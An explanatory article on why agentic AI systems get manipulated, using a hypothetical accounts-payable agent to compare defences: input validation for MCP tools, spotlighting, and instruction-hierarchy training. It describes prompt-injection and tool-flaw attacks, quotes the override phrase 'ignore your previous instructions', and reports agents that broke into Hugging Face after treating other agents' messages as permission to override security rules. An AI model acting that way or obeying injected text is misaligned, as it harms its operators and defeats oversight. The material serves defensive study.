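# Root causes of workflow manipulation in agentic AI systems

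## How an agent's workflow is manipulated

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads text, chooses an action such as opening a file or sending a message, reads the result, and chooses again. Companies use agents to write software, answer email and process invoices. Much of what an agent reads comes from people outside the company, and its next step depends on what it has read. Workflow manipulation exploits this dependence to make an agent take, skip or alter steps against the wishes of its operator (the business that runs it) or its user.

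The best-known method is prompt injection, in which a model treats text from a less trusted source as an instruction. The programmer Simon Willison popularised the name in September 2022, when a successful attack usually resulted in an embarrassing reply from a chatbot. An attack can do more harm when the agent can move money. Security specialists disagree about which design failure to blame. Some blame programs that pass data along unchecked, or models that fail to distinguish an operator's instructions from text in an email. Others blame tools of unproven origin, unmonitored tool descriptions, stored notes, or agents with more authority than their tasks need.

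### One turn of the loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) traces a single turn of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, which is the program around the model, first assembles a prompt from a system message, tool definitions, the developer's instructions, and then a list of inputs that ends with the user's request. According to InfoQ's (2026) summary of Bolin's account, these inputs include files such as AGENTS.md, which contains a software project's standing instructions for agents. If an agent has a memory, the prompt also includes notes from earlier sessions. Every item in Codex's initial prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority), which indicates how much weight the model should give it. The rule that higher roles prevail over lower ones is called the instruction hierarchy.

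A tool definition consists of a name, a description in ordinary English and a list of parameters, often with a short explanation of each. Whoever writes a tool therefore writes part of the prompt. Many tools come from outside suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard by which agents discover and call tools. An MCP server can change its list of tools mid-conversation. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but does not sandbox MCP tools, which have to enforce their own guardrails.

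Before the model runs, software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The operator's rules, the user's request, the tool descriptions, old notes and a stranger's email all become part of one sequence of tokens, as do the role labels.

The model then produces tokens, which software turns back into text. The text is either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request for one or more tool calls. Each call names a function and supplies its arguments. *AttriGuard* (2026) uses a formal model in which a new step begins only if the output contains a tool call. The model doesn't execute the calls itself. In Bolin's example, a user asks for a diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a call to the shell tool with a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command and appends the file's contents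 to the prompt, and the model then receives the whole extended prompt.

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, write the loop as a recurrence. At round k the model reads the context c_{k−1} and picks an action, which is either stop or call(t, x), where t is a tool and x its arguments. Ordinary code executes the call and returns an observation, and the context grows:

c_k = c_{k−1} ⊕ τ_k

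Here τ_k is the record of the new turn and ⊕ means appending. The rule never removes text. Codex replaces a long conversation with a shorter version once the conversation passes a size limit, but it does this to save space, not to remove text from doubtful sources.

### An accounts-payable agent

A hypothetical agent in a company's accounts-payable department reads suppliers' emails, queries a supplier database, converts foreign amounts with a third-party currency tool, keeps notes from one session to the next, and schedules payments. A clerk asks it to pay the invoices due this week. The agent opens an invoice from a German parts maker, looks up the supplier's record, gets the euro rate, finds its own note that this supplier wants the invoice number in the reference line, and calls the payment tool with an account, an amount, and a date. By then, its context contains text from the supplier,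 the currency tool's vendor, and its own past sessions, as well as from the company and the clerk.

In direct prompt injection, the attacker submits hostile text to the model in person. An example would be the clerk typing in text designed to get round the company's rules. In indirect prompt injection, the text sits in content that the agent reads while working, such as an email, a web page or a tool result. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) traces both kinds to one root issue, which is that instructions and data share the same natural-language channel. The indirect kind is the greater worry for the payment agent, because an honest clerk can set it off just by asking the agent to read the mail. The hostile text can also sit in a company's own database. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) describes an agent that is asked to summarise products, reads a hostile product description and deletes the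 table.

Wen and colleagues formally define indirect injection by comparing the record of a clean run with that of a run in which one tool result contains an injected instruction. Under their definition, an injection has occurred if the actions or observations differ. Taken literally, this is too broad, because the planted text itself changes the observations even if the agent ignores it. Workflow manipulation requires a change in the agent's steps that goes against the wishes of the operator or the user.

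### Control flow and data flow

An agent's control flow is the choice and order of its tool calls, and its data flow is the movement of values into the arguments of those calls. An attacker who alters the control flow can make the agent schedule a payment when a clerk asked only for a summary of open invoices. If the clerk does ask for a payment, an attacker can alter the data flow so that the agent schedules it with the wrong account number. The log then looks correct apart from that number.

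An attack on the data flow needs no instruction. Girrens and Wang point out that the agent can follow exactly the sequence of actions the user intended but send the money to an attacker's bank account. A filter that looks for commands in an invoice would find none. Wen and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for injected text that changes an argument, and they note that one attack can do both kinds of damage.

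*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an agent that searches the web for an installation guide and then follows it. The paper distinguishes this from prompt injection because the agent, in trying to help its user, turned the data into instructions without any prompting from the attacker. Under a broader definition, which requires only that the model treat untrusted text as an instruction, the case is still prompt injection.

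A defence can protect the control flow and leave the data flow open. Girrens and Wang built an agent that writes its entire plan before it reads any outside content, so no email can add a step, but the plan can still carry an attacker's account number into a payment. Their system also labels values by sensitivity and trustworthiness, and it rejects plans that would leak confidential data or let low-trust values drive sensitive actions. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests agents on everyday office tasks with and without planted attacks, these checks cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 53.0% to 29.0%. Girrens and Wang attribute the loss mainly to legitimate tasks that depend on outside data. Paying an invoice is one such task, because the amount due has to come from the supplier.

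Tracing the fault afterwards is also hard. In a conventional program, an investigator can follow each value because the code determines where it goes. But *Prompt Flow Integrity* observes that every input to a language model can influence the output to some extent. The payment agent's log would show which argument was wrong, but not necessarily which text made it wrong.

### Insertion and activation

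Hostile content can enter a system long before it does any harm. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 284 attacks, separates insertion, when an attacker places the content somewhere the agent may look, from activation, when the content changes what the agent does. In between, the agent has to come across the content and then treat it as an instruction, evidence or a sign of authority. After activation, the content may persist or spread until somebody detects it and cleans up.

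Girrens and Wang illustrate the delay with an invoice. On Monday, a user asks an agent to fetch an emailed invoice and save its details. The invoice contains an attacker's payment account and a malicious instruction, but neither has any effect that day. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay the invoice. If the stored instruction reaches the model while it plans, it can change the plan. If only the stored account number reaches the payment call, the plan stays as the user wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. A reviewer who looked only at Monday's session would see no payment, and Tuesday's session contains no new email to inspect.

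Timing also matters within a single task, because injected text stays in the agent's context. Wen and colleagues measured attack success on AgentDojo for an agent without defences. In four-round tasks, attacks succeeded 60.53% of the time when the injected text first arrived in round one, 15.38% in round two, 5.88% in round three and never in round four. They attribute the decline to the model processing an early injection again at each later decision. That is plausible, but differences between tasks may also explain part of the decline, because the round in which planted text appears depends on what the task asks the agent to read. In three-round tasks, the success rate fell only slightly, from 40.26% in round one to 35.00% in round two.

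### Six ways to misdirect a payment

Each of the rival diagnoses picks out a failure that could send the accounts-payable agent's money to the wrong place.

- An invoice carries an account number that differs from the one in the supplier database. The payment tool accepts any well-formed number, and no code compares the two.
- A line in the footer of a supplier's email orders the agent to send money to a new account. The model acts on it as though the finance department had written it.
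- Someone takes over the currency vendor's publishing account and ships an altered version of the tool. It returns the exchange rate along with false bank details for the supplier, which the agent copies into the payment.
- The code of the currency tool is honest, but its description contains a false line about a clearing account for foreign payments. The model reads the description along with the rest of its context, even if it never calls the tool.
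- In March the agent took a false change of bank details from an email and saved it as a note. In April it pays from the note, and nobody looks at the email again.
- The clerk asked only for a list of open invoices, but the agent also holds the right to schedule payments. A hostile email that could otherwise have spoiled a list produces a transfer.

These failures can occur together. The instruction in the email footer can cost the company money only if the agent can make payments and the payment tool accepts an unfamiliar account. Deciding which failure was to blame requires a rule.

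### The test of a root cause

Accident investigators have such a rule. NASA's *Root Cause Analysis Overview* (2003) defines a root cause as one of several factors that contributed to an undesired outcome and whose elimination or modification would have prevented it. A contributing factor may have helped the outcome along, but removing it "would not by itself have prevented the occurrence". NASA also asks investigators to keep digging until they reach the organisation. When a fuse blows, the root cause in its example is the missing maintenance budget and not the fuse or the short circuit. The dispute over agents is about design, so the counterfactual half of the definition is the useful one. It comes down to a question about one failure at a time:

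Would repairing this failure alone, with all else unchanged, have stopped the attack?

A failure is a root cause if repairing it would have prevented the manipulation, and a contributing cause if the repair would only have made the manipulation less likely or less damaging.

If the clerk in the email footer example had asked only for a list of open invoices, any one of three changes would have prevented the transfer: code that checked the payee's account against the supplier database, a model that never treated email text as an instruction, or an agent without permission to make payments. The attack therefore has three root causes. A filter that catches nine in ten such emails would probably have caught this one too, but it could have missed it, so the lack of a filter is a contributing cause. The number of root causes also depends on the task. If the clerk had asked the agent to pay the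 invoice, its permission to make payments would not have been a failure.

MITRE, an American non-profit organisation, maintains a public catalogue of software weaknesses, and its *Chains and Composites* describes how they combine. In a composite, several weaknesses must be present at once, and removing any one of them prevents the exploit. In a chain, one weakness creates the conditions for the next. For example, a program that miscalculates a size sets aside too little memory, and the data then overflows it. Two code scanners may report different links of the same chain, and both are correct. Some of the disagreement over agents may arise the same way, with each party reporting the link it knows how to look for. MITRE's glossary defines composites more loosely, requiring only that removing a weakness "eliminates or sharply reduces the risk". Under the stricter test, a weakness is not a root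 cause if removing it only sharply reduces the risk.

The test gives an awkward result if the false account number was in both the email and a stored note. Removing it from one would have left it in the other, so neither qualifies as a root cause, although the missing comparison with the supplier database still does.

The test also gives firmer answers about some repairs than about others. Ordinary code that compares two account numbers gives the same result however the email is worded, so an investigator can work out afterwards what it would have done. A change in a model's training only shifts probabilities, so its effect is less certain. The model in the footer example passes the test only because it is assumed to be perfect, and the example doesn't show that anyone can build such a model. Even if a repair would certainly have stopped the attack that happened, an attacker who knows about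 the repair may try another route.

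## The view that input goes unvalidated

Specialists in application security see little new in the manipulation of agents. To them, the payment agent is one more program that passes a stranger's text unchecked to an interpreter (software that executes text as commands). Web developers made the same mistake with databases in the 1990s, and they know how to correct it. *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure* (Kennedy, 2026), published by the security company Endor Labs, argues that MCP servers inherit the classical flaws and should be secured in the same way as other applications. *Stars Don’t Save You*, a study of public MCP servers by the security vendor TrendAI, blames "the industrywide lack of input validation in MCP tool parameters" rather than the negligence of particular suppliers. Both companies sell security products, but university researchers have reached similar results.

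### How a database keeps data apart from commands

In SQL, the language of most business databases, a query mixes commands with values. Suppose the payment agent's lookup tool builds its query by joining strings:

`"SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"`

When the supplier is called Brandt, the query ends in `name = 'Brandt'` and the database returns the account. But if the name is O'Brien, the query ends in `name = 'O'Brien'`, and the apostrophe closes the quotation early. The database takes the letter O as the value and tries to parse the rest as SQL, which only causes an error. An attacker who controls the name can put valid SQL after the apostrophe, and the database may then return every supplier's account or delete the table. MITRE catalogues this weakness as CWE-89.

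A parameterised query has a placeholder where the value would go:

`SELECT account FROM suppliers WHERE name = ?`

The program sends this template first. The database parses it and fixes what the query will do: read one column of one table, for rows where the name equals a value to be supplied later. The program then sends the value separately, and the database compares it with the stored names. The apostrophe in O'Brien cannot end the string early, because parsing is already finished. If an attacker sends SQL instead of a name, the database looks for a supplier with that text as its name and finds none.

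This remedy doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it also works against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. But it covers only values. If a clerk can choose which column to sort by, the program can't use a placeholder for the column name. It has to check the choice against a list of permitted names, called an allow-list. The remedy is well known, but some programs still don't use it, and MITRE ranked SQL injection second among the most dangerous software weaknesses in 2025.

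### Three places to check

Ordinary code can inspect an agent's data when outside text enters the context, when the model's arguments go to an API (the calls through which one program uses another), and when the API's response comes back.

When an invoice arrives, the payment agent's harness can check that the file is a PDF of reasonable size, convert it to plain text in a single character encoding, and remove invisible characters. If the task needs only the invoice number, date, amount and account, code can extract those fields and reject an invalid date or an amount outside the expected range. These checks catch damaged files, hidden text and values of the wrong kind. They can't catch a hostile sentence in the body of an email, because sentences are valid input there.

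Input validation can stop some workflow manipulation, but not all of it. *AgentLens* (2026), a work on security auditing for agents, lists a case in which Roo-Code acted on instructions in an HTML comment, which is invisible on the rendered page. Stripping comments from the input would have removed the instructions. In another case, an attacker supplied a coding standard that led Aider to write unsafe SQL. A coding standard is meant to guide the agent, and checking its format would not distinguish a bad one from a good one.

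The model's arguments are easier to check, because the program that receives them expects input in a definite form. Each MCP tool publishes an input schema that gives the type of every parameter. The payment tool's schema can require a number for the amount and a date for the due date. Further code can cap the amount and allow only the currencies the company uses. If an argument goes into a command or a web page, the code can also encode it so that special characters are treated as plain text. Most of the known trouble occurs during tool calls. Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, examined 53 reported flaws in MCP servers and found that 40 came into play when an agent called a tool and the other 13 when the server registered its tools.

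A schema alone is a weak check if its author gives every parameter the type "string". *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang et al., 2026) describes a tool on the lanhu-mcp server that takes a web address, extracts a project number from it and joins that number to a file path. The schema requires only that the address be a string, and no code checks that the project number is a number, so an attacker can put part of a file path in its place.

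Tool responses need the same validation as arguments. The payment agent's currency tool only has to return one number, so the harness could accept a rate within a plausible range and discard every other field. That would have stopped the altered currency tool from passing false bank details to the agent along with the rate. Few suppliers make such a check easy. Shi and colleagues collected the metadata of 1,856 MCP tools and found that only 234 declared an output schema. But if a tool returns emails or web pages, its response is prose, and a type check can't assess what the prose means. *AgentLens* lists a flaw of this kind in Roo-Code, which treated an untrusted MCP server's response as an instruction.

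### How an unchecked argument becomes an attack

Tool servers often wrap older programs that run from a command line. A shell, the program that reads command lines, treats certain characters as separators between commands. If a tool builds its command line by joining strings, an attacker who controls one of the arguments can add their own command, an attack called command injection (CWE-77 and CWE-78).

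*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) describes a vulnerability in mcp-server-git, Anthropic's official MCP server for the version-control program Git. Until a release in December 2025, the server forwarded arguments to Git's command line without sanitising them. Anyone who could influence those arguments, for example through prompt injection, could run commands with the server's privileges. The paper recommends calling a library function, or starting the program without a shell and passing each argument separately, which is the nearest equivalent of a parameterised query. With Git, the server also has to reject values that begin with a dash where it expects a branch or file name, because Git reads them as options.

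Path traversal (CWE-22) uses a file path that steps up to a parent folder to reach files outside the permitted folder. A tool meant to read only the invoices folder can end up in the payroll folder if it accepts such a path. The Git server had this flaw too. An operator could restrict it to one repository, but the server didn't properly check that the paths it received were inside that repository. To fix the flaw, the code must resolve the path to its final form before checking that it lies inside the permitted folder, because a check on the raw text can miss a different spelling of the same path.

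Server-side request forgery, or SSRF (CWE-918), affects tools that fetch web addresses. The server running the tool is often inside a company's network, so an attacker who chooses the address can reach machines that are closed to the public internet. Shi and colleagues trace an example in Markdownify, an MCP server that converts web pages to plain formatted text. Its schema required a string, and its code checked only that the string wasn't empty, so the address of an internal machine passed. A contributor then restricted the tool to web addresses outside the private ranges, but a user pointed out that the new filter could be bypassed by known methods. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes one way to bypass such filters, in which a domain name resolves to a harmless address during the check and to an internal one when the server fetches the page. The check therefore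 has to apply to the address the server connects to.

The model sometimes blocks these attacks by accident. Sun and colleagues found that agents tended to tidy up suspicious arguments, for example by escaping stray quotation marks or restoring a numeric project number. But this was no real protection, since in one case the researchers' software reworded the request over eight rounds until the agent passed the hostile argument on unchanged and the injected command took effect.

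### How common the flaws are

Published rates range from under 1% to over 80% of MCP servers, mainly because researchers count different things. The highest figures count risky operations. CloudTweaks (2026), a technology site, reports an Endor Labs survey of 2,614 MCP implementations in which 82% used file operations prone to path traversal and 34% used functions related to command injection. But any tool that reads a file uses a file operation, and most such tools may check their paths properly.

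Other researchers looked for actual flaws. In *Hunt Them All*, a study for TrendAI, Oliveira and Fiser used AI agents to search the source code of MCP servers and then reviewed some of the results by hand. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, ran automated tests against servers on the open internet. Several of these studies include CVE numbers, each of which identifies one publicly disclosed flaw.

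| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 24 MCP flaws disclosed by February 2026 | Review of CVE records | 18 due to poor input validation |
| Shi and colleagues | 53 flaws in 45 MCP servers | Review of CVE records and GitHub reports | 43 of the injection type, including 27 command injections |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 code repositories | Code analysis, then a working attack through an agent | 106 new flaws, 67 with CVE numbers |
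| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 suspected flaws from a scan of over 19,000 repositories | Second AI check, then review by hand | 93 genuine flaws |
| Padilla | 414 live servers in July 2026 | Automated probes | Signs of command injection on 38 and of SSRF on 29 |

The count by Sun and colleagues is the best supported, because they made an agent trigger every flaw. It is also a minimum, since their system looks for only command injection, SSRF and path traversal. In a test on 130 servers with known flaws, the system missed 10 (8%), but it had originally discovered the flaws in 67 of the 130 itself. If all ten misses were among the other 63, as seems likely, it missed 16% of the flaws that other people had found.

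The results of the AI scan should be treated with more caution. Manual review confirmed only 4% of the sampled suspected flaws. Oliveira and Fiser apply that rate to 19,000 repositories and estimate that about 770 are vulnerable, but it is a rate for suspected flaws, not repositories. Applying it to the roughly 15,000 suspected flaws they sampled from gives about 610 flaws in an unknown number of repositories. *Stars Don’t Save You* uses the same scan and counts 2,259 of 9,695 servers (23%) with problems beyond a lack of authentication. Oliveira and Fiser had confirmed only 93 flaws by hand, so most of that count must rely on the AI's judgement, and 23% is probably too high.

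Padilla's figures are 9% of servers for command injection and 7% for SSRF, while *MCP-38* cites an industry estimate of up to 30% for SSRF. Padilla's figures are also scanner findings, and the whole study found 68 vulnerabilities suitable for reporting to the servers' maintainers.

Similar flaws occur in agents and the frameworks for building them. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Make Agent Defeat Agent*, built an automatic detector for injection flaws in agents, and its findings have received 23 CVE numbers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TaintP2X*, traced paths from prompts to dangerous operations in 75 open-source repositories, and developers confirmed seven vulnerabilities. *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (2026), a study of 295 GitHub security advisories, found that injection flaws were the largest group and found no weakness unique to language models. This is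 good evidence that familiar flaws are common in these systems, but weaker evidence that new kinds are absent, because the study classifies flaws using MITRE's catalogue, most of whose labels describe conventional software.

These counts are also limited evidence about workflow manipulation. An attacker can exploit many server flaws by connecting to the server directly, without an agent, and Padilla's study covers only attacks of that kind. The studies show that many tool servers handle arguments badly, but not how often unchecked arguments are the reason an agent departs from its intended workflow.

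### An account number that passes every check

Suppose the payment agent reads an invoice on which an attacker has replaced the supplier's German bank account number with another one. A program can check that a German account number in the international format has 22 characters, starts with DE and has correct check digits, which reveal most typing errors. The attacker's number passes all these tests because a real bank issued it. A parameterised query would store it safely, and the payment tool's schema would accept it.

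An allow-list would stop the payment if code compared the account with the one on file for that supplier. This comparison is still validation, but it relies on the company's knowledge of its suppliers rather than the format of the number. The file has no account for a new supplier and an outdated one for a supplier that has changed banks. If the agent can update the file from an email, the attacker can change the file first and then send the invoice. The company therefore needs to confirm new account details in a way the attacker doesn't control, such as by calling a telephone number it already has.

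The same limit applies to actions. A request to delete a table can name a real table and satisfy every rule of the database, even if nobody at the company wanted it deleted.

### The objection to the SQL comparison

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He argues that comparing the two problems is dangerous, though he accepts that they look alike because in each an attacker's data ends up as an instruction.

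He argues that the difference lies in how databases and language models process text. A database treats instructions and data differently, and a parameterised query enforces that separation. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. It has no parsing stage that ends before the untrusted text arrives, so a developer has nowhere to put a placeholder. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated in the way that SQL injection attacks can be". Developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterised query may connect a model to powerful tools and wait for a fix that never comes. He would rather treat the model as a confused deputy, a program that outsiders can trick into using its privileges for them.

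He also warns against deny-lists, which block known bad phrases. A filter can reject an email containing the phrase "ignore your previous instructions", but an attacker can reword the request in endless ways. Deny-lists were a poor defence against SQL injection too, but database programmers had a better alternative.

The argument is strong on its key point, because the operator's rules and a stranger's email reach the model as one sequence of tokens. But next-token prediction alone doesn't prevent a model from learning to ignore orders in an email. Whether training can produce such a model is a separate dispute, about roles. Even a very successful model of this kind would only be unlikely to obey those orders, whereas a placeholder in a database query works for every possible string.

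OWASP, a non-profit organisation that ranks software risks, also treats the two problems separately. Injection is fifth on its 2025 list for web applications, and prompt injection is first on its separate list for applications built on language models.

### Marking untrusted text

Before the NCSC's article, researchers at Microsoft had tried to give models a visible boundary between instructions and data. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) proposed three ways to mark untrusted text, each with a warning in the system message not to obey the marked text. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space in the text with an unusual character, so the marking is continuous. Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which a capable model can read.

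On a summarising task with GPT-3.5 Turbo, delimiters roughly halved the attack success rate from around 60%. Datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. Encoding also made GPT-3.5 Turbo noticeably worse at ordinary tasks, though GPT-4 still performed well. Hines and colleagues advised against delimiters because an attacker who learned the symbols could add their own.

These results come from models dating from 2023 or earlier. All 1,000 test documents contained variations of one simple attack that tried to make the model reply with a single keyword. The models had no tools to misuse, and nobody rewrote the attacks to get past the marking.

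Google later tried a version on emails, inserting a marker every eight characters in the sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that the marking worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the phrases that trigger an injection, and that it would probably work less well against attacks in some other languages. This suggests that the marking made hostile phrases harder to recognise as commands, and that the model hadn't learned to treat marked text as data. That fits David C's account better than the original hope for spotlighting.

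### Where validation still works

David C's objection applies to text that a model reads. A database, a shell or a payment system still processes commands and data differently, so checks on the arguments it receives work as well as they did before agents existed. He doesn't dispute this, and he advises relying more on deterministic safeguards, meaning ordinary code that limits what the system can do, than on keeping malicious text away from the model.

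The record of repairs partly supports this reply. Shi and colleagues examined 41 repaired flaws in MCP servers and found that 37 were no longer exploitable. The other four show that programmers can get a check wrong, as they did in the first Markdownify repair. The repairs were also laborious, changing an average of 204 lines of code across three files.

Shi and colleagues conclude that developers need an alternative to repairing each server. They rewrote tool descriptions to warn the model about likely flaws and had it reconsider each call. In tests with GPT-4o, 56.61% of attack attempts succeeded without these measures, 6.69% with the warnings alone and 0.04% with both. Even a warning about the wrong kind of flaw lowered the rate to 9.89%, so the warnings may work largely by making the model more cautious in general. The warnings also leave the server's code unchanged, so an attacker who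 can connect to the server directly bypasses them.

Fixing the code removes the flaw for every caller. If an injected instruction had led an agent to send a malicious argument to the old version of mcp-server-git, a correct check on that argument would have stopped the command from running, even if the model still followed the injected instruction. The missing check therefore counts as a root cause of that attack under the counterfactual test. But the agent would still have been following the attacker's instruction, and its next tool call could have done harm using only valid arguments.

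## The view that models fail to enforce roles

Many AI developers look for the fault in the model, because checks on arguments don't change which instructions it follows. OpenAI traces prompt injections, leaks of private information and forbidden answers to one root cause, that "the model may follow the wrong instruction". On this view, the payment agent should have ignored the instruction in the email footer because the email was labeled as a tool result, not as a request from the clerk.

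### How a role reaches the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its published rules for how its models should behave, defines five roles for messages. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, user messages from the person using it, assistant messages from the model, and tool messages from programs such as a mail reader. The application, not the model, assigns these roles.

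When software converts the prompt into tokens, it adds a role tag to each message, usually a few reserved tokens that mark, for example, the start of the user's turn. Nothing in the model's design stops the words after a tool tag from influencing its next step as strongly as the words after a developer tag, so a tag makes a difference only if the model has been trained to respond to it. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Bolliger and Jäger, 2026) repeats a comparison by Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI, who likened this lack of built-in enforcement to running everything in kernel mode, the state in which an operating system's own code has unlimited rights.

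### Lost labels and ignored labels

A model can appear not to enforce roles because the application lost the role label before the text reached the model, or because the model ignored a correct label.

Suppose the payment agent's developer writes code that fetches the week's emails and pastes them into the user message, below the clerk's request. The model receives a single message tagged as the clerk's. An instruction in an email footer looks like part of the request, and even a model that respected roles perfectly would carry it out. If the code instead adds the email as a separate user message after the clerk's, the result may be worse, because under the Model Spec a later instruction replaces an earlier one of the same rank. The email's author could then overrule the clerk.

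The mistake is easy to make because OpenAI also describes the user role as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". The remedy is to quote the data or mark it as untrusted, since OpenAI's rules give such text no authority, even inside a user message. Tool descriptions raise a similar problem because a system or developer message can contain an outside supplier's wording.

In the other case, the harness labels the email as a tool result, but the model obeys it anyway. In *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) see a failure to respect the instruction hierarchy in a recent incident. OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override security rules in their system messages.

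A programmer can repair a lost label with ordinary code, but an ignored label calls for further training or a change to the model. If the harness mislabelled the email and the model also tends to ignore labels, fixing only one fault would not have prevented the transfer, so neither passes the counterfactual test for a root cause. To tell the cases apart, an investigator needs the exact prompt, including the role tags, and not just a log of the email's text.

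### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace and colleagues introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024, ranking system instructions first, then user, then tool. They trained GPT-3.5 to follow it using artificial examples of conflicting instructions. OpenAI later added the developer role, so the order is now system, developer, user, tool.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, a paper from OpenAI, state the rule formally. Let B_0 be the set of all possible responses, and let C_i be the set of responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting down from the highest role. Then:

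B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, if at least one response belongs to both sets

B_i = B_{i−1}, otherwise

The symbol ∩ stands for the responses that two sets have in common. Each role narrows the responses that the higher roles allow. If a role's instructions would leave no response, the model ignores the conflicting instructions.

In the accounts-payable example, suppose the clerk asks the agent to pay an invoice from a supplier called Brandt. While doing this, the agent reads an email in which an attacker has planted an instruction.

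| Role | Instruction | Responses that remain |
|---|---|---|
| System | Never reveal passwords | All responses that reveal no password |
| Developer | Pay only accounts in the supplier database | Those that also make no payment to an unlisted account |
| User | Pay Brandt's invoice | Those that pay it into Brandt's listed account |
| Tool | Send Brandt's money to a new account | None would remain, so the agent ignores this instruction |

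The rule gives the right answer here only because the developer restricted the accounts. Without that restriction, the clerk's request allows any response that pays the invoice, including those that send the money to the new account. The attacker's instruction therefore narrows the set of allowed responses without emptying it, and an agent that followed the rule would pay the attacker.

### Requests that contradict nothing

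An attacker can also request an action that doesn't conflict with the user's task. If the email asks the agent to forward the supplier list to an outside address, the agent can do so and still pay the invoice correctly. Ranking tool text last doesn't prevent this unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids forwarding the list. Developers can't prohibit every unwanted action in advance, so the model must also treat tool text as having no authority to give instructions.

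The Model Spec includes this second rule. It places tool messages in a category called "No Authority", along with the assistant's earlier messages and any quoted or untrusted text. The model is supposed to collect candidate instructions from the Model Spec itself and from the unquoted plain text of system, developer and user messages, and only then resolve conflicts among them. An order in an email therefore never becomes a candidate, even if it contradicts nothing. In the formula, a tool message's C_i contains every possible response and so excludes none. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary on the first version, that version had a similar rule, which required the model to treat instructions inside tool outputs as information.

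Delegated authority is an exception. If the clerk asks the agent to follow the steps in a supplier's registration guide, the guide gains authority for that task. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a system message that requires an agent to obey an authenticated permission checker. A document that only claims to contain the checker's decision doesn't have that authority. The model has to distinguish the document from the checker's actual decision, even though both may arrive as tool results.

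### Training a model to respect rank

Training of this kind can go wrong in several ways. If a task is hard, a wrong answer may show only that the model couldn't do it. If another language model grades the answers, it may misjudge them. In one example, a system message allowed only the labels "positive", "negative" and "neutral", and a developer message called for a capital letter. The model correctly answered "positive", but the grading model scored the result as a win for the attacker. A model can also learn to refuse anything that mentions a password, which protects the password but makes the model less useful.

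Guo and colleagues designed the IH-Challenge training set to avoid these problems. Its tasks are simple, such as keeping a four-digit PIN secret, answering in a certain data format, or including the word "kiwi". Some tasks combine two to six such rules, and others ask the model to extract an item from a message and report it in a strict format. The set also includes harmless requests reworded to look forbidden, such as a request for a dummy PIN for testing, and the model fails these if it refuses. Each task has its own grader, a short Python program that checks the response against the higher-ranking instruction. The attacker controls only the lower-ranking message, so the grader remains valid whatever the attacker writes.

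A separate language model without safety guardrails acts as the attacker. It drafts a message, tests it on the current version of the model in training, and revises the draft based on whether the grader passed that model's response, up to a fixed number of tries. The final draft goes into the training task. The model in training then answers several times, the grader scores each answer, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The attacks become harder during training because the attacker tests them on a model that keeps improving.

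Guo and colleagues applied this method to GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness over 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Resistance to adaptive human attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection benchmark | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, which includes prompt injection | 88% | 91% |
| Harmless IH-Challenge requests handled correctly | 79% | 100% |
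| Win rate in chat against OpenAI's o1 model | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

Scores on science and mathematics tests hardly changed, so the main drawbacks were the small losses in chat quality and user preference. When Guo and colleagues left the harmless-looking requests out of the training set, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but helpfulness on safety-sensitive conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%.

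The human attackers were 127 paid workers who could revise their attacks after each failure. Those who succeeded on a given combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually of $510. They beat the original model on 36.2% of tasks and the trained one on 11.7%, even though they made more attempts on the trained model (an average of 52 per task, compared with 33 on the original). Adding a second copy of the model to check each response cut their success rate to 7.1%.

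These results are good for a chatbot but less conclusive for agents. The workers attacked tasks such as guarding a PIN or avoiding a banned word, and didn't try to redirect a tool call. The perfect score on prompt injection came from a fixed set of attacks in an internal OpenAI benchmark, and the gain on CyberSecEval 2 was only three points. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacker against the finished model, the attacker's success rate gradually rose.

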